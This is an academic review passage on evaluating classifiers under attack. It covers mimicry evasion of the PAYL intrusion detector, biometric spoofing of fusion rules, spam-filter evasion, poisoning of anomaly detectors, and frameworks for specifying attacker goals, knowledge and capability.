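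Their own disguise matched the profile much more closely, especially when they spread the intrusion over several packets. The intrusion got past PAYL only if every packet scored below the threshold. The table shows the fewest packets that worked, first for the version of PAYL that counts single bytes and then for the version that counts pairs of bytes.

| PAYL's false positive rate | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
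|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

None of these settings stopped the intrusion. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, as in Wang and Stolfo's best result, the attacker needed only one large packet. Raising the rate to 10% forced the attacker to use more packets, but the department received about 311,000 packets on an average day, so PAYL would have flagged about 31,000 normal ones. Counting pairs hardly helped because it raised the scores of normal packets as well as disguised ones, and the operator then had to raise the threshold.

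This is strong evidence against PAYL, even though it comes from one intrusion and one department's traffic. It is much weaker evidence about other detectors. The disguise imitates byte frequencies because PAYL checks nothing else in a packet's contents, and Fogla and colleagues acknowledge that a detector looking for executable code inside packets might still catch it. They also suggest having the detector count pairs of bytes a secret, randomly chosen distance apart, so that an attacker who knew the algorithm would still have to guess the distance. They had only preliminary results for this.

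Anyone who wanted to test a different kind of detector would have to design a new disguise. The result is also hard to compare with others, because it is a number of packets, and tests of spam filters and fingerprint readers have no equivalent measure. And the test covers only exploratory attacks, not attacks on PAYL's training traffic.

### How hard it is to find the best disguise

Later in 2006, Fogla and Lee, in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, tried to make the test less dependent on PAYL. They called the earlier methods ad hoc because those methods relied on rules of thumb that suited PAYL but not necessarily other detectors. They wanted a procedure that would take a detector and an intrusion and automatically produce disguised versions of the intrusion, so that a defender could evaluate the detector.

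To do this, Fogla and Lee described detectors in a common form, the finite automaton. An automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a byte value. A packet matches the detector's model of normal traffic if its bytes trace a path along the arrows. The version of PAYL that counts pairs has a state for each byte value, and an arrow joins two states if that pair of bytes occurs in normal traffic. Each arrow also has a probability, so a packet can match normal traffic more or less closely. Fogla and Lee argued that several other detectors that examine packet contents fit this form too.

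Finding a disguise then becomes a search for an encoding of the intrusion that follows a permitted path. Fogla and Lee proved that this problem is NP-complete, even for a very simple kind of encoding. They showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, into a disguise problem that has a solution exactly when the 3-SAT instance does. A method that always found a disguise quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP quickly. No known method does this in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding the disguise that best matches the probabilities is at least as hard.

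The proof gives the defender little protection, because it is about exact solutions in the hardest cases, whereas an attacker only needs a disguise that scores below the threshold. Fogla and Lee gave the problem for single-byte PAYL to a commercial optimisation program, which took 6.5 seconds on average to come within 0.2% of the best possible solution.

The later study reused the traffic, intrusion and detector from the earlier one, so the results are comparable. Against single-byte PAYL, the new disguises scored almost the same as the old ones. This showed that the earlier ad hoc method was close to the strongest attack of its kind, which the first study alone could not have shown. Finding the best disguise was harder against the version of PAYL that counts byte pairs, so the later study used a search that improves a random starting point step by step. The search beat the old method in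 most cases, but sometimes got stuck and did worse.

Fogla and Lee's procedure is more general than the first, but they tried it only on PAYL. It also applies only to detectors that examine packet contents and fit the automaton form.

### Making fake fingers

In biometrics, an attack sample can be a physical object, so a natural test is to make fakes and present them to the sensor. Matsumoto and colleagues drew attention to this kind of attack in 2002 with artificial "gummy" fingers. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues cite a 60% acceptance rate for fingers made from gum and gelatine in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*.

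A test with real fakes covers the whole system, including the sensor and any liveness detection, which checks whether a reading comes from a live person. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, treats liveness detection as at least as critical as matching. For such attacks, Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* defines a spoof acceptance rate, the chance that a system accepts a previously recorded sample of the right user, such as a recording of their voice. Android distinguishes this from the false acceptance rate, the chance that a system accepts a randomly chosen incorrect input.

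The result of a spoofing test depends on the sensor, the material and the skill of whoever made the fakes, so a 60% acceptance rate on one fingerprint reader doesn't carry over to another. These tests are also slow because someone has to copy the traits of many enrolled users. Akhtar and colleagues found existing collections of fakes little help because most didn't record whose finger each fake copied, so nobody could work out how well it matched that person's template. They also knew of no collection that included fakes of several traits.

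That gap mattered because designers were recommending systems that check several traits, such as face and fingerprint, partly as a defence against fakes. They commonly assumed that an impostor would have to fake every trait at once.

### Giving the impostor the real user's score

In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009) tested this assumption without making any fakes. In the systems they studied, a separate matcher scores each trait, and a fusion rule combines the scores into one decision. If a fake were a perfect replica, its scores would follow the same distribution as the real user's. A tester can therefore use existing recordings, replacing the impostor's score for the "faked" trait with a genuine one and leaving the other score unchanged.

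Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009) report results from a test of this kind in *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*, a companion paper in Portuguese. They created "virtual users" by randomly pairing people from a fingerprint collection with people from a face collection. They trained the fusion rules on 40 of these users, tested them on the other 60, and averaged the results of ten random pairings. In the simulated attack, each impostor presented their own fingerprint with a genuine image of the victim's face.

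One of the rules they tested was the likelihood ratio, which gives the fewest errors when the score distributions are known exactly and nobody presents fakes. For each trait, the rule divides the probability of the score for a genuine user by its probability for an impostor. It then multiplies these ratios and accepts the user if the product is above a threshold. Suppose an impostor's fake of the victim's face gives a ratio of 5,000, and the impostor's own fingerprint gives 1/20. The product is 250, so a system with a threshold of 100 lets the impostor in, although the fingerprint clearly didn't match.

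Ling and colleagues set the threshold so that the likelihood ratio rule accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors. At that threshold, it accepted impostors who used the victim's face 42.99% of the time. A weighted sum of the two scores also did much worse under attack.

How bad this is depends on the system it is compared with. A system that checked only faces would accept a perfect replica as often as it accepts the real user, so adding a fingerprint check stopped more than half of these impostors. But a system that checked only fingerprints, with the same false acceptance rate, would accept about 0.1% of them, because a copied face wouldn't help them. Adding a face check to that system would make it easier to fool with a fake face. Hariri and Shokouhi (2011), in *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems*, likewise found that combined systems were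 generally, but not always, more robust than single matchers against simulated fakes.

Ling and colleagues also tested two fusion rules designed to resist fakes. One used fuzzy logic, and the other extended the likelihood ratio to allow for possible faked traits. At the same setting, they accepted 4.71% and 4.33% of impostors who had faked the victim's face. On ordinary data, however, the standard likelihood ratio rule was among the most accurate. Similarly, the more accurate of Lowd and Meek's spam filters had been easier to beat when the spammer could test them.

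The improvement may also be partly due to the choice of test. The new rules use a security rating for each trait, which Ling and colleagues set by hand. For the extended likelihood ratio, they assumed that a fake face would succeed 70% of the time and a fake fingerprint 30%. They then simulated a fake face, the attack the rules were best suited to handle. The rules would presumably have done less well against a fake fingerprint. Rodrigues and Govindaraju, in *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, later described such ratings as subjective, typically just "low, medium, high".

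Two studies in 2010 extended the finding. In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju reported that false acceptances rose sharply whether the impostor faked the face or the fingerprint, and noted that every additional trait gives an intruder another weak point to look for. Johnson, Tan and Schuckers used scores from face, iris and fingerprint matchers to examine cases in which an impostor had faked some but not all of the traits.

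These studies were easy to run because they assumed a perfect replica, so the testers needed only existing recordings or scores. But the method bypasses the sensor and any liveness detection, and it doesn't measure how hard the replica would be to make. Akhtar and colleagues called it a worst case that may be unrealistic in many settings. Fingerprints are not trivial to fake, and a guard would notice someone holding a photograph up to a camera.

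They proposed a scale instead. The scores of a simulated fake follow a distribution somewhere between those of impostors and genuine users, and a number α, the "fake strength", sets its position. If the scores are normally distributed, with mean μ_G for genuine users and μ_I for impostors, the mean for the fakes is

μ_F = α μ_G + (1 − α) μ_I

and the same formula gives the standard deviation. An α of 0 means that the fake does no better than the impostor's own trait, and an α of 1 is the perfect replica.

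Akhtar and colleagues applied this to the scores of 517 people, combining scores from each of two face matchers with fingerprint scores from the left or right index finger. The likelihood ratio rule could be highly vulnerable even at low fake strength, so the earlier finding didn't depend on a perfect replica. But they chose the scale for its simplicity, because they had no suitable measurements of how actual fakes score. A designer could use the scale to see how quickly a system got worse as fakes improved, but not to find out how strong a gelatine finger would be.

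## Why tests were built case by case, and the argument against it

Fogla and Lee called earlier attempts to disguise attacks from intrusion detectors "ad hoc". In 2014 Biggio and colleagues applied the term to the whole field. They reviewed about twenty studies, including the tests of PAYL, SpamBayes and the Hotmail filters. Most dealt with one application, one classifier and one attack, and simulated the attack using knowledge of that problem and rules of thumb. A designer with a different problem couldn't use the techniques directly.

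### Why researchers improvised

Biggio and colleagues give one reason why tests were built case by case. Researchers wanted either to expose an unnoticed weakness or to check a classifier against a known attack, and one convincing demonstration was enough for either purpose. Fogla and colleagues, for example, needed only a single disguised intrusion to show that PAYL was vulnerable, and a procedure that also worked for fingerprint readers would not have strengthened their case.

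Theory gave designers little help. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that essentially all data mining algorithms assume that the data miner's actions don't affect the process producing the data. Lowd and Meek complained a year later that most evaluations of spam filters ignored the spammer. They followed the example of security experts, who analyse networks, operating systems and ciphers by attacking them. A few researchers built mathematical models of attackers, but Biggio and colleagues thought that these did not yet give designers practical guidelines.

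Attacks also have to work in practice, so people must still be able to read a misspelled sales pitch, and a disguised intrusion must still break in. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, give an example from malware, or harmful software. An attacker can add instructions that never run to a program, which may fool a detector that reads the program's code but not one that watches what the program does. A tester therefore has to know both the malware and the detector to see which changes are worth simulating. Biggio and colleagues accept that the choice of attack scenario ultimately depends on the application, and it seems fairly safe to infer that this kept tests specific to each application.

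Two other reasons are likely, though these are also inferences. Mail and network traffic are private, so researchers tested on what they could get, such as their own inbox or their department's traffic, and outsiders couldn't easily try a new attack on the same data. Private data can't be the whole explanation, because Wittel and Wu used public archives and still improvised their tests.

The strongest attack was also hard to compute for many classifiers. Fogla and Lee had proved this for one family of intrusion detectors. According to Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, earlier methods for finding the best evasion did not cover neural networks or most other non-linear classifiers. Testers had to use rules of thumb for those classifiers. But the difficulty of computing the strongest attack explains little about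 tests of spam filters that add up word weights, because the best words to add to a message are those with the most strongly legitimate weights. Lowd and Meek used rules of thumb because their simulated spammer couldn't see the weights.

### The argument for a general procedure

Biggio and colleagues don't set out their case as a numbered argument, but it comes down to five premises:

1. A classifier's accuracy on past data doesn't predict its performance under attack.
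2. It is better to anticipate attacks than to wait for them.
3. The results of ad hoc tests don't carry over to other systems, and nobody can compare them.
4. A designer can describe what attacks have in common without reference to any one application.
5. Simulating attacks changes design decisions.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to simulate attacks at all, and the researchers who built their tests case by case had already acted on them. The argument for a single procedure depends on premises 3 and 4, and premise 5 is the reason the procedure is worth developing. Biggio and colleagues support premises 4 and 5 with worked examples from spam filtering, biometrics and intrusion detection.

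### Does accuracy predict security?

The older tests support premise 1. PAYL and the likelihood ratio rule for combining biometric scores both did well on ordinary data but badly under attack.

These cases don't show how often accurate classifiers fail, since researchers who set out to expose a weakness usually publish when they find one. Some classifiers held up, as CRM114 did against padded spam.

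A more accurate classifier isn't always less secure. Lowd and Meek studied two spam filters, and which one was easier to beat depended on whether the spammer could test them. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers, one more accurate when nobody is attacking and the other better once the attack is strong enough. A designer needs to know how a classifier performs both with and without an attack, because a filter that performs badly on ordinary mail is useless however well it resists attack.

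The premise therefore holds if it means that accuracy on past data isn't enough, but it doesn't follow that a simulated attack predicts how a classifier will perform in use. Lowd and Meek wrote that because spammers are unpredictable, nobody can know how effective a filter really is until it is in service. This also applies to a filter that has passed a simulated attack.

### Waiting for attacks, or anticipating them

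Premise 2 compares two ways for a designer to respond to attackers. In a reactive arms race, the attacker studies the classifier and finds a way past it, the designer studies the attack and repairs the classifier, and the cycle starts again. The designer usually repairs it by retraining it on the new attack samples or adding features that detect them. Domingos (2004), in the abstract of a talk on *Adversarial Classification*, called this "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction of the classifier" and said it was the only solution available.

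Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) use image spam as their example in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*. In the mid-2000s, spammers began to put their text inside attached images, where most filters couldn't read it. Designers responded by storing signatures of known spam images and running text-recognition software on suspicious ones. Spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat both measures, and designers turned to classifiers trained on the visual features of images. Image spam later declined, but Roli and colleagues say the cause is debatable. The countermeasures may have deterred spammers, or the images may have taken too much time to generate and too much bandwidth to send.

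In a proactive arms race, the designer tests the classifier before it goes into service by modeling an attacker, simulating the attack, and measuring the damage. If the damage is serious, the designer develops a countermeasure and repeats the process with the improved classifier.

This follows the principle of security by design, which holds that a system should be secure even if the attacker learns how it works. The alternative, security by obscurity, relies on keeping the details secret. Biggio, Corona and colleagues don't rule out secrets, but they want designers to justify each one. Testers who follow security by design often assume that the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features.

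Biggio and colleagues expect proactive testing to delay each step of the reactive race, because attackers will need more time, skill and money to find a weakness. This is plausible, but they argue from general principles and don't measure any delay.

Roli and colleagues simulated an attack that designers could learn about without waiting for a break-in. Some face recognition systems update a user's stored template with new images that closely match it. The simulated attacker submits a series of fake faces under the victim's name, so that the template gradually turns into the attacker's own face and the attacker no longer needs a fake. In the reported results, which cover one attacker and one victim, the attacker already had a high chance of getting in after about half the series, and the system increasingly rejected the victim. Roli and colleagues did not report anyone trying the attack on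 a system in use.

### A defence that only reacts

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) challenged the view that anticipating attacks is always better than reacting to them. They studied how an organisation should divide a security budget, not how to build a classifier.

They represent the organisation's system as a graph. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and has a reward for the attacker. Each edge is a step that the attacker can take from one state to another. The defender divides a budget B among the edges. If the defender spends d on an edge, using it costs the attacker d / w, where w is the edge's "attack surface", a measure of how hard it is to defend. An attack is a path through the graph, and Barth and colleagues measure the attacker's incentive by the return on attack:

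return on attack = sum of the rewards on the path / sum of the costs on the path

Suppose an attacker has to break into a web server, worth 1, to reach a database, worth 9. The web server's attack surface is 9, the database's is 1, and the defender has a budget of 18. If the defender spends 9 on each, taking only the web server costs the attacker 1 and earns 1, and taking both costs 10 and earns 10. The return is 1 either way. If the defender spends everything on the database, the web server costs nothing to attack and the return is unlimited. If the defender spends everything on the web server, the attacker pays 2 and earns 10, a return of 5.

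A proactive defender with full knowledge can work out the even split in advance. Barth and colleagues' reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the graph and learns about an edge only when someone attacks through it. After each attack, the defender multiplies the weight of every edge on the path by β^(−1/w), where β is between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights to fit the budget. With β = 0.5, an attack on the database doubles the weight of the database edge but raises the web server's by only 8%, because money spent there achieves less.

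Barth and colleagues proved that this defender eventually does almost as well as the best fixed defence, even against an attacker who sees every allocation before choosing a path. If E is the number of edges, T the number of attacks, and m the average of 1 / w, the attacker's average extra profit is at most

B √(ln E / 2T) + B (ln E + m) / T

With 20 edges and m equal to 1, the bound is about 25% of the budget after 50 attacks and 1.8% after 5,000. They proved a similar result for the return on attack.

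A reactive defender can even do better than a proactive one who misjudges the attacker. Suppose ten targets look the same, but only one is worth anything to the attacker. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one has to divide the budget evenly, so the attacker's return is ten times what it would be if the defender had known. The reactive defender learns from the attacks which target that is, and wastes less on defending against attacks that never come.

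Barth and colleagues state that the result depends on two conditions. No single attack can be catastrophic, since a defender who doesn't survive the first attack can't learn from it, and the defender must be able to move the budget around without penalty. The model also assumes that the defender sees each attack once it has happened.

Spam filtering comes close to meeting these conditions. One delivered spam does little harm, users report what gets through, and retraining takes little effort. In Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests, retraining worked especially well when they duplicated the most recent examples. But retraining also makes causative attacks possible, and Barth and colleagues' model has no equivalent of an attacker who corrupts the defender's learning. Intrusion detection fits the conditions less well, because a single intrusion can be disastrous and the operator may never learn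 about one that the detector missed. Fingerprint systems also fit less well, because replacing sensors is harder than reallocating a budget.

Rubinstein also co-wrote the chapter in which Biggio, Corona and colleagues advocate the proactive approach. They concede in a footnote that reactive defences can be competitive "in certain abstract models".

### What it costs to defend too early

Böhme and Moore (2010) reached a related conclusion with a different model, in which a defender faces 25 threats and can pay to block each one. In every round the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked threat, if it is profitable. The defender knows only roughly what each threat would cost the attacker. The table compares a defender who has one chance to buy defences with one who can buy more after seeing attacks.

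| Defender's uncertainty (σ) | One chance: defences bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: defences bought at the start | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At σ = 1, the defender who can wait suffers more attacks but earns a 52.8% return on security spending, compared with 31.2% for the defender with only one chance to spend. At σ = 4, the defender with only one chance is too unsure where to spend and buys nothing.

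Böhme and Moore's real-world example is the British banks' switch from signatures to PINs for card payments. The banks correctly expected less fraud with lost and stolen cards in Britain, but they did not foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and purchases made without the card present. Böhme and Moore add that their model counts only the defender's own costs, so a firm may rationally leave a weakness open even when other people bear the consequences.

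Neither model is much of an argument against testing in advance, though, because both are about when to pay for defences. Biggio and colleagues' designer simulates an attack first and pays for a countermeasure only if the damage is serious. In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender is uncertain how much each attack would cost the attacker, which Lowd and Meek's word counts roughly estimate. If testing reduced σ from 4 to 1, a defender with repeated chances would face attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 15.7%. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model by treating security work before release as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty and raise the attacker's costs.

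Each test scenario takes a specialist's time, and a designer could always try more. Testing also reveals more about a classifier's weaknesses than about which of them attackers will exploit. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that simulations don't account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker, and they recommend proactive testing as a complement to reacting to attacks. That claim is weaker than premise 2 but better supported. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) reports that research has nevertheless tended to split into two schools. One tries to increase the effort needed to degrade a classifier, and the other tries to reduce the time needed to detect an attack and repair the damage.

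### Do the results of ad hoc tests carry over?

Biggio, Corona and colleagues state premise 3 most fully. They call the application-specific studies indispensable for understanding particular problems, but say the results are hard to generalise. As a result, they say, the evaluation often has to start over in a new application and is hard to compare with earlier studies.

The difficulty of comparing results is real, as the conflicting spam tests showed.

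A general procedure would only partly solve the problem of comparing results. In the older work, researchers could compare results when they shared data and measures, as in the DARPA evaluations and Fogla and Lee's follow-up on PAYL. Two designers who followed Biggio and colleagues' procedure with different mail and different limits on the spammer still couldn't compare their figures, but they would have written down their assumptions. Stating the spammer's goal, for example, would have settled whether SpamBayes's "unsure" verdicts counted as successes.

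The numbers from ad hoc tests generally don't transfer to other systems, but the methods sometimes do, as mimicry attacks did. Biggio and colleagues simulate fake faces and fingerprints with the method that Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju had used, and they say that designers can use any of the older techniques to make attack samples within their procedure. Their own numbers don't transfer either, because their evaluation is empirical and so depends on the data, which they list as an intrinsic limitation.

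A specialist might reply that a narrow, realistic test is more useful than a broad, abstract one. Someone choosing a fingerprint reader for a door would probably learn more from trying fifty gelatine fingers on it than from a simulation that bypasses the sensor. Biggio and colleagues call making fakes "a cumbersome task" and assume perfect replicas, which they admit may be too pessimistic. Karlberger and colleagues' test also supports the specialist's view, because it covered all of SpamAssassin, not just the word weights.

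This is a good reason to keep doing specialised tests, but it doesn't help a designer choose which ones to do. Testing with fifty gelatine fingers would not show whether an attacker could gradually replace a stored template. A designer who begins by asking what an attacker might want, know and be able to do is more likely to think of both attacks. Biggio and colleagues concede that their procedure gives only high-level guidance on how to simulate an attack, and that detailed guidance has to come from the application. A test with physical fake fingers can therefore supply the attack samples for one scenario in the general procedure.

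## What an attack scenario must specify

The idea of writing down what an attacker wants, knows and can do is about ten years older than the general procedure of 2014. Researchers working on different problems contributed its parts, and they disagreed about how much knowledge to assume the attacker has and whether an experiment can show that a classifier is secure.

### An attacker who knows everything

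Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer each have costs and gains. In their simplest test, a delivered spam is worth 20 units to the spammer and each added word costs 1. The spammer finds the fewest words that will get a message past the filter, and adds them only if they cost less than the delivery is worth. If five words are enough, the spammer adds them and gains 15, but if it would take 25, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

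Dalvi and colleagues ran this test on a collection with the same numbers of spams and legitimate emails as Stern and colleagues' collection. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spams before the attack and all of them afterwards. They then built a filter that anticipates the spammer. For each incoming email, it works out which spams the spammer would have disguised as exactly that message, and adds their probabilities to the evidence for spam. This filter missed 93 of the disguised spams. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, the naive Bayes filter missed 408 and the new filter missed 164.

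These results depend on each side knowing all of the other's costs, and on the spammer knowing every probability the filter has learned. Dalvi and colleagues admitted this was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess.

### An attacker who has to find out

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and learns the rest by sending test messages. The attacker also has an ideal spam, xᵃ, the one with the best sales pitch. Any other message x has a cost that depends on how far it departs from the ideal:

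a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. If every aᵢ is 1 and the features record only whether each word is present, the cost is the number of words the spammer added or disguised. The spammer only needs to find a low-cost message that the filter accepts, not learn the whole filter.

Lowd and Meek proved that a spammer can always get past a filter that adds up word weights with at most twice the minimum number of changes to the ideal spam, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The spammer starts from a message the filter accepts and lists every word in which it differs from the ideal spam. The spammer then undoes any difference not needed to get past the filter and tries to replace pairs of differences with a single new one, until neither step works. If the result still had more than twice the minimum number of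 changes, the message with the fewest changes would contain one that lowers the spam score more than the two weakest changes in the result combined, and the spammer would already have made that swap.

The spammer never has to work out the weights. Doing so would be hard, since Lowd and Meek also proved that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the classifier's decision is NP-complete.

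They tried the method on the two Hotmail filters from their other 2005 study, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median disguise changed 23 words against the naive Bayes filter and 10 against the maximum entropy filter. The typical disguise changed 14% more words than the minimum needed for naive Bayes and 17% more for maximum entropy, and the worst changed 50% more. The median number of test messages was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. With only the 1,000 most common words, these medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000, but the disguises needed a few more words.

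These figures leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search could not start, because swapping words in the body of the email never changed the filter's verdict. Even so, assuming perfect knowledge of these filters was less extreme than it sounds, because a spammer who could send a few hundred thousand test messages usually did almost as well as one who had a copy of the filter.

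### Writing the assumptions down

In 2006 Cárdenas and Baras listed what a security evaluation should state. They took cryptography as their example, because its definition of a secure cipher includes a description of the attacker. Their list has seven items:

- what the system is meant to achieve
- which designs the designer can choose from
- what information the attacker has
- what the attacker can do
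- how the evaluator measures performance
- what the attacker's goal is
- what else the evaluation assumes

They called a system secure if no attacker who fits the description can make the measure worse than the stated value. They thought the last item especially important, because an attacker will start by violating the classifier's assumptions.

In one of their examples, an intrusion detector raises an alarm for 75% of intrusions and 50% of normal events. For each event, an operator decides whether to investigate the audit log, the computer's record of what happened. Investigating a normal event and ignoring an intrusion count as equally bad mistakes. The attacker can't disguise an intrusion, but knows the operator's strategy and chooses p, the share of events that are intrusions.

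An operator who always ignores the logs is wrong with probability p. One who investigates everything is wrong with probability 1 − p. One who follows the alarm is wrong with probability

0.5(1 − p) + 0.25p = 0.5 − 0.25p

The attacker can exploit each of these. If the operator ignores the logs, the attacker makes every event an intrusion, and the operator is always wrong. If the operator follows the alarm, the attacker can stop intruding altogether, and the operator is wrong half the time because of false alarms. The operator does best by choosing at random, ignoring the logs one time in five and otherwise following the alarm. The probability of error is then

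0.2p + 0.8(0.5 − 0.25p) = 0.4

The terms in p cancel, so the error is 40% whatever the attacker does. No strategy can guarantee a lower error, because if the attacker sets p to 2/5, ignoring the logs and following the alarm are each wrong 40% of the time, and the operator's other options are wrong 60% of the time.

The safest strategy depends heavily on the attacker's goal. In what Cárdenas and Baras call an evaluation attack, the attacker wants exactly the opposite of what the evaluator measures, in this case as many mistakes as possible. In a base system attack, the attacker has a separate goal, such as getting in undetected. The "secure" random strategy is safest against the evaluation attack. But if the intruder in this example only wants to get in, an operator who uses that strategy misses 40% of intrusions, while one who always follows the alarm misses 25%.

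Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, also published in 2006, use the same numbers in a setting where the first goal makes more sense. The operator of a wireless network is trying out "watchdogs", devices that report neighbours for failing to forward other people's data. Anyone who benefits from not forwarding data wants the trial to fail, and so gains from every wrong report.

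### Proving a limit on the damage

Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, proposed that the evaluator formally specify the classifier and the attacker's constraints, work out the best possible attack, and derive an upper bound on the harm it can do.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analyse a simple kind of intrusion detector, citing PAYL as an example. The detector averages n normal inputs to find a centre, and raises an alarm for any input further than a distance r from it. Because normal traffic changes, the detector keeps updating the centre with new inputs that it has accepted. The attacker knows the detector completely and can send new inputs, but can't alter old ones. In this causative attack, the attacker tries to drag the centre towards an intrusion until the detector accepts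 that intrusion.

Kloft and Laskov proved that the attacker does best by always sending an input that is exactly r from the current centre, in the direction of the intrusion. If the detector discards an old input for each new one, then each attack input moves the centre by r/n on average, and after i of them the centre has moved by

D = i / n

measured in units of r. If the detector never discards anything, each new input counts for less than the one before, and the movement is at most

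D = ln(1 + i / n)

If n is 1,000, an attacker trying to move the centre by 5r needs 5,000 inputs in the first case and at least 147,000 in the second. But a detector that never discards old inputs also adapts very slowly to the legitimate changes it is updated to follow.

The attack is much weaker if other people's traffic keeps arriving. Suppose the attacker controls a share ν of the inputs and the normal ones are centred on the original position. The attacker's inputs push the centre outwards, while the normal inputs pull it back. Each new input changes D on average by

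(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

so the centre stops moving, on average, when D reaches ν / (1 − ν). An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move it by only 0.11r, however long the attack lasts. With half the traffic, the limit is r. This calculation assumes that the detector goes on accepting all normal inputs even after the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call that assumption "rather artificial" and drop it in a later part of their analysis.

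### The model of 2014

Biggio and colleagues combined ideas from this earlier work into a model with four parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The designer states the first three, and the strategy follows from them, assuming the attacker acts rationally.

The attacker's goal combines the kind of security violation (integrity, availability or privacy) with how targeted the attack is. The designer expresses it as a quantity to maximise or minimise. A spammer might maximise the share of spam that gets through. Someone trying to extract a user's stored fingerprint from a biometric system might minimise the number of attempts needed.

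The table lists the items in the other parts. Its last column shows what each item was in Wittel and Wu's test, in which adding common words to a short spam message got it past SpamBayes but not past CRM114.

| Part | Item | Wittel and Wu's spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Kind of violation, and how targeted | Integrity; one spam, in many variants |
| Knowledge | Training data | None |
| Knowledge | Features | The filter looks at words |
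| Knowledge | Learning algorithm and kind of decision rule | The filter is statistical |
| Knowledge | Learned parameters, such as word weights | None, but has some idea of which words look like spam |
| Knowledge | Feedback from the classifier | None |
| Capability | Influence on training data, test data or both | Test data only |
| Capability | Effect on the proportions of the classes | None |
| Capability | Which samples the attacker controls in each class | All the test spam, no legitimate mail |
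| Capability | Which features the attacker can alter, and how far | Can add up to 400 words and remove none |
| Strategy | Change in class proportions | None |
| Strategy | Share of each class altered | All the test spam |
| Strategy | How the features change | Random words from a list of common ones |

Most of the entries are easy to reconstruct, but the test leaves some of them incomplete. The goal doesn't specify whether an "unsure" verdict counts as a success. It is also unclear how much the spammer knows, because removing spammy words from the list requires some idea of how the filter would score them.

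The third gap is in the strategy. The 2014 model requires the best strategy that the spammer's knowledge and capability allow. A spammer who has only public word lists can do better than choosing common words at random, as Lowd and Meek showed with ranked lists. This gap matters most for CRM114, which did well against a weaker spammer than Wittel and Wu's scenario permits.

Some items have to be interpreted loosely to fit other applications. For an impostor who fakes a fingerprint or a face, Biggio and colleagues list the targeted user's identity under "training data" and the traits that the system checks under "features". The designer also has to work out which features an attacker can alter in a given application, including whether some are correlated and can't change independently.

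### How later lists divide the same items

*SoK* by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) describes attackers by their goals and capabilities, which include what they know. In its example, an insider who can inspect an intrusion detector is a stronger attacker than an eavesdropper who sees only the network traffic. The scenario also covers the system around the classifier, from the sensors that collect the data to the action that follows the classifier's decision.

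The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The last three match the parts a designer specifies in the 2014 model, and the stage largely corresponds to "influence". For classifiers, the kinds of violation are also the same, namely availability, integrity and privacy. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse and lists supply-chain attacks separately.

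NIST's classification is meant to provide a common vocabulary, so it has no equivalent of the attack strategy. A designer can use it to identify the kind of attack Wittel and Wu simulated, but not to determine whether a spammer with the same knowledge could have done better.

### Proofs and simulations

Once the designer has specified a scenario, they can simulate the attack on data, as Biggio and colleagues do, or analyse it mathematically, as Kloft and Laskov do. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments can't establish security, because security depends on what could happen rather than on what happens on average.

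A simulated attack gives only a lower bound on the worst possible damage, because a cleverer attack might do more. Designers would rather have an upper bound, which a proof can provide.

The proof is correct, but its guarantee applies only if the model matches the operator's situation. In the audit log example, the guarantee of 2/5 assumes that intruders can't disguise what they do. Suppose they learn to, as Fogla and colleagues did against PAYL, and the detection rate falls from 75% to 25%. The operator's error under the same random strategy then becomes 0.4 + 0.4p, which reaches 80% if every event is an intrusion.

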